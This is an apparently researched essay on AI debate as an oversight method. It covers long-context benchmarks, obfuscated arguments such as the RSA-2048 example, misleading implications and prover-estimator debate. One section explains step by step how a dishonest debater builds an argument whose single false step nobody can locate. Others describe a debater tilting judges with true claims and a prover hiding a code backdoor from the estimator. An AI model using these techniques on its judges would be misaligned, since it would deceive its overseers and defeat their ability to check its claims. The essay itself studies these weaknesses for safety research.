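The easiest questions about a long text depend on a single piece, such as a number hidden in unrelated prose. Leading models can reliably find such a number among a million tokens. Harder questions depend on every piece, but each piece can still be read alone. Even harder questions depend on how the pieces relate to each other.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces OOLONG, a benchmark of questions where nearly every piece of the input matters. In its synthetic part, the input is a long list of short texts that fall into a few categories, such as spam and ordinary messages. The texts are not labeled, and the model has to say, for example, which category is most common. GPT-5 scored 85.6 out of 100 on lists of 8,000 tokens and 46.4 on lists of 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 to 62.4.

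Bertsch and colleagues then gave four models the correct category of every text, and their scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models could judge the individual texts well enough but made errors when combining the results. Sometimes they gave no answer. On lists of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro ran out of tokens while reasoning on 45% of them. A program that asked a model about one text at a time and counted the replies would avoid most of these failures, as Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge.

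They therefore added a part that is harder to divide, made from transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons* for four or five hours at a time. The players interrupt each other, return to old subjects and sometimes revise what happened earlier. GPT-5 scored 58.7 when it read a whole transcript of about 55,000 tokens, but about 16 points lower when it had to search for relevant remarks in up to five steps instead of reading everything.

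Zhang and colleagues tested their method on one set of OOLONG's synthetic questions. They also wrote a variant, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer lists every pair of entries that meets some condition. The score penalizes both missing and wrong pairs.

| System | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Average cost | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
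| GPT-5 with code but no further calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| GPT-5 with one level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5 with up to three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.1), text in a file | 48.0 | $0.98 | 6.5 | $2.99 |

The jump from 0.1 to 76.0 probably overstates how much better the system is at analyzing pairs, because an answer can be a very long list, which is easy to assemble with code but hard for a model to write out directly. The tests are also small, with 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for pairs, so the difference between 56 and 58 on OOLONG amounts to one question.

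The cost shows that the system did not read every pair. An entry in this dataset has about 39 tokens, so 32,000 tokens hold roughly 800 entries, which form about 320,000 pairs. Reading them all would take about 25 million tokens and cost more than $6 at GPT-5-mini's price, but the average run with one level of calls cost $0.33. The system almost certainly labelled each entry once and used code to form the pairs. Zhang and colleagues saw another model, Qwen3-Coder, work through the entries line by line in this way. When Qwen3-Coder could not make further calls, it had to rely on keywords.

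Dividing the work can also make a model perform worse. Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0 on OOLONG when reading directly and 48.0 with one level of calls, but only 26.0 with two, partly because errors in its code spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, found that DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG with one level and fell to 33.7 with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when reading directly, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. Dividing a text may not help a model that can already read the whole of it well.

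Good hints about how to divide a problem can reverse such a loss. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems made of connected subproblems. It solved 26.0% of the mathematical ones directly, 5.6% when it divided them itself, and 32.0% when it also received hints. Across all subjects, the scores were 38.7% directly, 50.6% with its own divisions, and 65.6% with hints. These results partly support Wentworth's doubts about division, because the ability to solve the parts was not enough. They also support the reply that somebody may need to work out a good procedure only once.

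### Fifty million pairs

Suppose a supervisor of the drug company's 10,000-passage file has no such hints and checks every combination of passages. The file contains 49,995,000 pairs and about 1.67 × 10¹¹ triples. If each passage has 100 tokens and reading costs 25 cents per million tokens, as it did for GPT-5-mini, reading every pair costs about $2,500, every triple about $12.5 million, and every group of four about $42 billion. Even if prices fell a thousandfold, reading every group of four would cost about $42 million, and the company could spread its trick over five passages.

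If a judge wrongly objects to one innocent combination in 100,000, the supervisor would also have to deal with about 500 false alarms among the pairs and 1.7 million among the triples.

A cheaper way to cover all the pairs is to use larger pieces. The supervisor could divide the file into 100 blocks of 100 passages and give a model two blocks at a time. Every pair of passages would then appear together in at least one of 4,950 calls, for a total of about $25. Three blocks at a time would cover every triple for about $1,200. However, a model that receives two related passages together may not connect them. A call with two blocks contains 19,900 pairs of passages in 20,000 tokens, and the model has to notice the one pair that matters. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, GPT-5's scores on OOLONG had already fallen to between 84 and 76, and those questions only required it to sort texts into simple categories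 and keep track of them.

Labeling the passages first avoids most of this work, as it did in OOLONG-Pairs. A supervisor who suspects that the company removed its failures can label each passage with the patients it leaves out and the patients its results describe. This takes 10,000 short readings, and a program can then compare the labels for all 50 million pairs almost instantly. The same approach works for triples if the program can use the labels to discard most combinations early. As with the hidden subset of shares, having a shortcut matters more than the number of combinations, but labels provide one only if the supervisor has thought of the right question to ask about each passage.

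None of these tests has an adversary, so a high score gives no guarantee against one. OOLONG's synthetic part is especially easy, because Bertsch and colleagues removed every text that two fairly weak models both put in the wrong category. This was reasonable, since one confusing text can spoil many answers, but an adversary would write confusing texts on purpose. A system that uses search terms to choose what to read is also vulnerable, because an adversary who can guess the terms can avoid them.

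Failures carry over to adversarial inputs much more directly. If a summariser drops clues that look trivial, a company can make an important detail look trivial, and if a model loses track of long lists, an adversary can submit one. The adversary only has to find these weaknesses and write text that exploits them.

Training can remove some of them. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small model to divide OOLONG lists of 32,000 tokens and tested it on lists of 256,000. Its scores on the long lists rose together with its scores on the short ones, while a model that read the lists directly improved much less on the long ones. They suggest this is because good division gives every call a familiar input, even when the whole task is new. Barnes gave a similar reason for trusting judges who see only small pieces. This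 is an advantage with honest texts, but the drug company's report also consists of familiar pages, and only their combination is unusual.

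## The RSA-2048 argument, whose false step nobody can find

The drug company misled its judges with pages that were all correct. Judges can also accept a long argument for a false conclusion when one of its steps is false but nobody can say which one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published those primes, and finding them is far beyond any publicly known method.

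It is still easy to show that the number isn't prime, because some tests do this without finding a factor. One test uses Fermat's theorem that dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by an odd prime N leaves remainder 1. For N = 15, dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves remainder 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a test T shows that the number is composite. To show that we can trust T, the honest debater claims that a lemma L is true and that L implies T never classifies a prime as composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If both were true, the number would have no prime factors.

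The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest claims is false, but can't tell which. The reason is easier to see with a smaller number, such as 8,051. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so we only need to search from 2 to 89. Anyone who could always tell whether the factor was in the lower or upper half of the range could keep halving the range and find 83 after at most seven answers. For RSA-2048, about 1,024 answers would be enough. A debater who could reliably identify the false half could therefore factor the number.

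The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that one of its two steps must be wrong but not saying which. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides the range into quarters and then eighths, and the honest debater divides the proof of L into smaller lemmas. However finely they divide their arguments, one debater says a step is correct and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong.

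### What the judge sees

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The argument fails because of a few false steps, but neither debater knows where they are, and there are too many steps for a simple search to find them. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

A sound argument can look the same. It may also be long, with many steps that would each ruin it if false, and a dishonest opponent can claim it has a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

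Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, finding 50 correct steps should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only about 51%. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would need to check 950 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a person could check every step.

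Random checks work much better if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 steps are false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one false step.

The honest debater might also be able to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. This is why Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would cause trouble in a real debate, and offer it only as a simple illustration. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would therefore be good evidence that the proof is correct, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean very little. The judge could probably also check the whole proof, since it is fairly short.

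Researchers have considered a more direct test, in which the honest debater multiplies two secret primes, gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and asks which half of the range contains a factor. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, this discredits the opponent's claims about RSA-2048. But the copy can admit that it doesn't know, and the judge then has to decide whether the two problems are similar enough for that admission to matter. For many questions, it is also unclear how to produce a similar problem with a known answer.

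Barnes and Christiano expect amplification to have the same difficulty. A decomposition tree may contain questions that the model can't answer and can only guess at. A supervisor can't always tell such a tree from a good one without working through all of it.

### How to hide one false claim among a thousand

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its mistake is. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues for both A and "if A, then F". An if-then claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the debater's two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

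The debater then has to support each claim with two more. To support A, the debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and makes two claims. The first, P, is "if B, then A", and the second is "if P, then A". If A is true, both are true, so this step adds no new mistakes. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can support "if A, then F" in the same way. This gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

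Debates in ordinary language allow a looser version. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend the false answer easily.

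### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues encountered this problem when they ran debates between people about physics questions. Some of the judges they recruited online were inattentive, so they added a screening test. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the physics problem themselves.

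As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Their examples include problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only evident way to find the mistake in these argument trees was to look at every node. Even near the root, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

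The honest arguments were also long. Two trees each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters almost agreed about the claims at the leaves, and their largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic. If an argument has 60 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 55%. At 96% per step, it is 9%. A judge with a little reasonable doubt about each step may therefore reject a good argument.

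The scoring rules have to handle such small differences. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains 0.03 bits on the honest one when the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 bits. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but the honest debater's advantage becomes tiny in a long obfuscated argument. If the honest probability for a step is 99.9% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the average advantage is only 0.002 bits.

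Honest experts often have to give arguments that differ from their actual reasons for believing a conclusion, so a rule against such arguments would exclude honest ones too. A physicist may see the answer quickly because of experience with similar problems, but a layperson can't check that experience, so the physicist has to construct a longer argument from simpler claims. One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert might recognise a suspicious approach only because similar approaches had turned out messy before, and that debate is probably bad at conveying this kind of knowledge.

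The evidence from these debates is mainly worked examples. The team had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts, who might have found some of the mistakes. But people may not be especially good at constructing obfuscated arguments, and an AI system might be better at it.

### When every claim is true

If perfect judges checked every step of an obfuscated argument, one of them would find the mistake. The drug company's report contains no such mistake. Barnes and Christiano also encountered this problem in their debates, and call it misleading implications, where a dishonest debater makes several correct claims that together suggest something false. The honest debater has to choose one of the claims to dispute, but they are all true.

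Their solution is to let the debaters dispute the inference. Each round includes an extra question: which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round? Suppose 200 patients started the drug company's trial, doctors withdrew 100 because their condition worsened, and 90 of the remaining 100 improved. The company concludes that the drug helps 90% of patients. The honest debater can accept the facts on pages 40 and 212 but dispute this conclusion, because the 90 patients who improved are only 45% of those who started. The judge now has both facts and can easily check the calculation.

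Ought's proposal to let the second expert write claims about a film review would have allowed the same kind of reply.

A debater can also mislead a judge by changing what a word means. On one page, "patients" might mean everyone who started the trial, and on another only those who completed it. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy's explanation contradicts what the debater says later, the opponent can show this to the judge.

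Debating the inference is an improvement because it gives the honest debater a false claim to attack. But it works only if the honest debater has noticed the connection between the pages. Even then, the company can defend the inference with an obfuscated argument, such as a thousand-step statistical analysis that supposedly shows the withdrawals made no difference. The honest debater would know the analysis was wrong but might not be able to find the mistake.

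Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have harmful effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually several honest ways to win, so a debater can choose among true claims, framings and orders of presentation to serve some other aim. The paper shows in a mathematical model that a debater can do this while obeying the rules and keeping its chance of winning high. Each round's effect can be small, but the effects add up over a long debate, as the slight tilts did in the company's 10,000-passage file. The paper proposes checking for patterns that persist over many rounds, which limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work. Debating the inference doesn't help here, because the inference is sound and the verdict is correct.

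### Twenty-three bits for the judge to read

In theory, a judge can settle an enormous debate by reading very little of it. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. One debater writes down the result of each of the 999,999 XOR operations in the parity tree. The other points to an operation with a wrong result. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation and three more for its two inputs and its result. If the result doesn't match the inputs, the first debater loses.

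This is an example of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a question correctly, and prove that it is at most log₂ s + 3 for a calculation with s logical operations. They also show that the judge can't do much better. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places that might affect the verdict, so if the answer depends on a million bits, the judge has to read about 20. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

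However, these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The parity example doesn't depend on this assumption, because a computer can quickly repeat all the calculations and find a wrong one, but RSA-2048 does. If the dishonest debater divides the range into a million parts and claims that none contains a factor, the honest debater needs only 20 bits to name a part where the claim is false, but doesn't know which part that is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debate with limited computing power as an open problem for their bounds.

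Before studying obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters who understood a problem could explore a small part of a huge argument and show that the rest was trustworthy. If the debaters have unlimited computing time, even the original form of debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters' computing time is limited, we can trust their answers only for problems in a class called MA. These problems have proofs of reasonable length that a checker, which may make random choices, can verify in a reasonable time.

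One reader suggested that each debater write out a complete argument at the start, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. This works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, though the reply called it close to how debate would probably run in practice. Li and colleagues call obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for theoretical work on debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* avoids this obstacle for arguments that are stable enough to tolerate small errors.

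### Models that notice a mistake but can't locate it

The honest debater needs to locate mistakes as well as notice them, and language models are often worse at locating them. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked experts to edit wrong solutions to difficult science questions so that the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, flagged 95.8% of the 191 flawed solutions but correctly identified the error in only 61.8%. It also wrongly rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions, so part of its success at noticing flaws came from rejecting too many solutions.

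The 61.8% may understate how well o3-mini did, because it is sometimes unclear which error comes first. Even a model that received the correct solution for comparison identified the expected error only 73.8% of the time.

Mistakes were especially hard to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. In one test, Recchia and colleagues used explanations that were right about whether a computer program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model, o3-mini, identified the problem in 23.6% of them, and human programmers did so in 26.4%, though the programmers often disagreed. Readers who see a wrong conclusion know to look for a mistake, but a local judge who sees one step without the conclusion doesn't have this clue.

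Stronger models show a similar gap. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models had written to problems from recent mathematics competitions, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 scored 89.7 out of 100 for deciding whether a solution contained a mistake, but 70.6 for finding the first wrong step. These scores average a model's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that always answered "no mistake" would score 50. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, so under the AND rule they would approve almost any argument.

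Errors are even harder to find in research papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) took papers from a machine-learning conference and used AI models to plant errors that each invalidated an important claim. The models being tested on the 713 cases were told to look for errors. The best, GPT-5, found the planted error only 19.2% of the time with three guesses and 39.1% with ten.

Giving a model more text at once can make its reports nearly useless. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when it read papers one at a time, but only 2.8% when it read a large batch. It also reported absurd errors that were not in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". Such false reports would hurt an honest debater by making a sound argument seem to contain mistakes.

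Smaller pieces can help when the model has a method for making them. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a mathematical proof into smaller steps and translates the suspicious ones into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The task was to find the first wrong step in a proof or report that there was none. On 350 competition-level proofs, GPT-5.4 was right 72.3% of the time when reading directly and 81.4% with this method. On 200 university-level proofs, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5%.

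The translation needs care because Lean might prove the right conclusion by a different route. If an argument goes from a to b and then to c, a proof that c follows from a doesn't show that the step from a to b is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore check each small step separately, and check that its translation means the same as the original.

In all these tests, somebody had planted the error or an expert had already located it. An obfuscated argument is harder because even its author doesn't know where the mistake is, so these results probably overestimate how often a model would find the mistake in one. Better models may not help if both debaters improve together. An honest debater who learns to factor 617-digit numbers can expose the RSA-2048 argument, but a dishonest one can then switch to a number with 1,234 digits.

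## Fifty papers out of ninety-nine: conclusions that hang on a single piece

An obfuscated argument works because one false step in a thousand is enough to ruin it. Other arguments can survive many false steps. Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that the amount of checking an argument needs depends on how easily errors can overturn its conclusion.

In one example, an AI system called Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge will accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If at most 49 do, she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. A second system, Bob, can check one of the 66 at random, which gives him about a one in four chance of catching a lie. Ten such checks would catch at least one lie about 95% of the time.

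If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie about one of those 50 is enough to make it false that most of the papers support it. Bob then has a 2% chance of finding the lie if he checks one of the 50 at random, and to be certain he has to check them all.

### Counting the ways to overturn a conclusion

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how easily a conclusion flips when some of the answers it rests on are wrong. To define it, we take Alice's answers to the subclaims and look for sets of answers that would reverse the conclusion if we reversed all of them together. Each such set is a sensitive block. We then give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total is

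ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i, the blocks containing i satisfy Σ w_B ≤ 1.

Roughly, ρ counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion. Blocks that overlap have to share their weight, so they count as fractions.

With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks don't overlap, so each can have weight 1, and ρ = 50. With 66, a block needs at least 17 papers. If the 66 papers are arranged in a circle, every run of 17 neighbours is a block. There are 66 runs, and each paper is in 17 of them, so each run can have weight 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

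To show that no other choice of weights does better, we can put weights on the papers instead. We give each paper i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and make the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By a standard theorem, this minimum equals the maximum above. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers meets the condition, and the sum is again 66/17. According to *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016), this minimum is the same, up to a constant factor, as an older quantity called randomised certificate complexity. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines that quantity by the average number of queries a verifier needs when it chooses them at random.

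If all 99 subclaims must be true and Alice says they are, each one can overturn the conclusion alone, so ρ = 99. ρ is also 99 if the conclusion depends on parity, meaning whether the number of true subclaims is odd. No rule can give a higher ρ, because every block contains at least one subclaim and each subclaim can carry a weight of at most 1. Parity is the worst case because it reaches this limit whatever Alice's answers are, while "all must be true" reaches it only when she says the conclusion is true. If she says it is false because subclaim 12 is false, it can be overturned only by showing that subclaim 12 is true, so ρ = 1.

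| Rule and Alice's answers | Fewest lies that reverse the conclusion | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 true | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority, 55 of 99 true | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All must be true, 99 of 99 true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |
| Parity, any answers | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

### A debate in which fragile arguments lose

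The last column matters because a subclaim such as "this paper is correct" may also be too hard to check directly. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Alice first divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it exceeds a limit agreed beforehand, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ, and Alice has to defend her answer by dividing that subclaim in turn. After d rounds, they reach a question small enough for a person to answer, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

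Suppose Alice's original claim is false. Correcting all her wrong answers would correct the conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. The probability that she is still defending a falsehood when they reach the person is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ.

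With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob has a 1/64 chance of catching Alice in each run. If each claim rests on 99 others, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but Bob needs only about 64 runs on average to catch her, and 293 runs give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Each run requires one answer from a person.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't have to know which of Alice's answers is wrong, whereas the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example was stuck because he knew there was a mistake but couldn't find it. Knowing where the lie is doesn't help Alice, because she can't control which subclaim Bob picks. Li and colleagues prove that being honest is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, provided that Alice can find a decomposition that stays within the limit.

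The proof covers only trees in which correct answers to the subclaims give a correct conclusion. The drug company's tree didn't meet that condition, so Bob could have checked every page without finding a lie.

### Why clever checking doesn't help much

Sixty-four runs can't be fairly compared with the result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which a judge needs only 23 bits to settle a dispute about a million, because that result lets the debaters do unlimited work. In a similar earlier protocol, the person answers a single question, but the debaters still have to work through the whole tree.

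Under the same assumptions, no method can succeed with many fewer than ρᵈ questions in total, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. If Bob reads ten of the 50 supporting papers, then however he chooses them, at least one paper has no more than a 20% chance of being read. If that paper is the bad one, he will probably miss it. Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole tree. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then a checker who asks m questions can distinguish the true case from the hardest false case with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the checker must ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, which is 58 when ρᵈ is 64.

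This lower bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box. The checker can ask a person a question and get an answer, but can't work out one answer from another, although real answers are often related. If Bob finds that a researcher made up the data in one paper, he will look at that researcher's other papers next, and may find the remaining lies much faster than the bound allows. The bound also takes Alice's tree as given and requires every leaf to contain a different question, because if they all contained the same one, a single answer would be enough.

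Some famous results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the inner workings of a computation. Doing the same for human judgement would require somebody to "read the code", which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They hope a less drastic change to the assumption might still lead to better protocols.

### The earlier version, with probabilities

An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, depended on the same quantity. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that recursive debates about human judgement tend to run into obfuscated arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes to deal with this by letting Bob admit that he doesn't know where the mistake is.

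Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

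Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that each of 1,000 ranges contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true and says that RSA-2048 is certainly not prime. These estimates are consistent if exactly one range contains a factor and each range is equally likely to contain it. To earn much, Alice would have to point to the range with the factor, and she can't find it either.

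A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when Alice is honest. If all 1,000 of her subclaims are true, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1% on each subclaim. Alice can't gain much by pointing out such a small error, so she may get no credit for a correct argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires an honest Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In the example, a 0.1% chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion false every time, so ρ must be at least 1,000. The paper shows that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

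With a stable argument, if Bob is badly wrong about a claim, he must be noticeably wrong about some part of it. The possible reward also grows by a factor of ρ in each round. If Bob lies at first, he eventually has to start telling the truth or contradict the person at the end. Either way, Alice then gains more than she has lost.

Completeness, the guarantee that an honest Alice can win, requires stability, because she loses if a true claim has only unstable arguments. Soundness, the guarantee that a dishonest Alice can't profit on average, holds without it, so Brown-Cohen and Irving call the assumption "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

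The 2026 protocol improves on this in several ways. Prover-estimator debate is sound on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy also has to suit the Alice he faces, and his computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, but about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. The proof that a suitable Bob exists describes a procedure for building him, but nobody can run it because every step uses the correct answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists reducing the players' computation as an open problem.

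The theory also assumes that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if she knows where the mistake is and he doesn't, Irving replied that if Alice is a stronger model, we should expect arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against. This is a serious weakness if the adversary wrote the input, because it may have planted the mistake. For example, a programmer who has hidden a backdoor can point to the line that Bob rated as probably harmless.

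An early version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, whereas the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two can differ greatly. In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob gives the last subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true overall, but no chance if the first 999 are true. Chen, Li and Xun, who later worked on the 2026 protocol, found and fixed the error.

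### How much this settles

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the paper's title was a bit misleading. Irving agreed. The July 2026 version still has the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

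Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why Barnes didn't consider this a larger advance, since the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments. Barnes answered that the difficult part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can protect itself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. That seems right, and it applies to the 2026 protocol, in which Alice also loses if her argument is too fragile.

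The disagreement is about how often honest people have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. If three independent pieces are each 90% reliable, a majority of them will be right 97.2% of the time. But the judge has to know that the pieces are independent, and nobody has shown how often such evidence is available in practice. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations and has no compact way to justify its choices.

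Pfau suggested testing this with questions about mathematics textbooks. Two debaters who have read a proof would argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, and the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps would not reveal the switch. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

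The answer matters for plans to use debate in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one requirement of its safety case.

### What an adversary gains from fragility

If a judge accepts fragile arguments, an adversary should make every false conclusion depend on as many pieces as possible and lie about only one. Dividing such an argument into levels doesn't make it easier to check. The drug company's tree had ten chapters of thirty pages, all of which had to be honest, so ρ is 10 at the first level and 30 at the second, and the product of the two is still 300.

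A judge who refuses fragile arguments forces the adversary to lie many times, and then random checks work. The judge can still accept some arguments whose steps must all be true. With a limit of 4 and three levels, Alice can use four subclaims per step, or 64 leaves in total, because 64 runs are enough to check an argument of that size. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion informally, that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive many mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They wrote that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson with that much confidence.

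Refusing fragile arguments also lets the adversary block a true conclusion by making it fragile. Suppose 66 of 99 papers correctly report that a drug damages the liver. The company can't change those papers, but it can publish 32 more that find no damage. Now 66 of 131 papers support the claim, which is the smallest possible majority, and ρ rises from 3.9 to 66. An honest Alice who reports this count loses the debate. The new papers don't have to be correct, because the rule counts only correct papers that support the claim and treats all others as votes against it. A better rule would leave out incorrect papers, but then Alice has to show that they are incorrect, which may take another long argument.

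### "This program has no backdoor"

Some claims are fragile whoever makes them. A program with 10,000 functions has no backdoor only if none of the functions contains one and no combination of them creates one. Even if we ignore the combinations, ρ is 10,000, and if one function is bad, Bob has only a 5% chance of finding it by inspecting 500 at random. Someone who claims that the program has a backdoor only needs to point to it, so ρ is 1. A judge who refuses fragile arguments can therefore learn that a program is unsafe, but rarely that it is safe.

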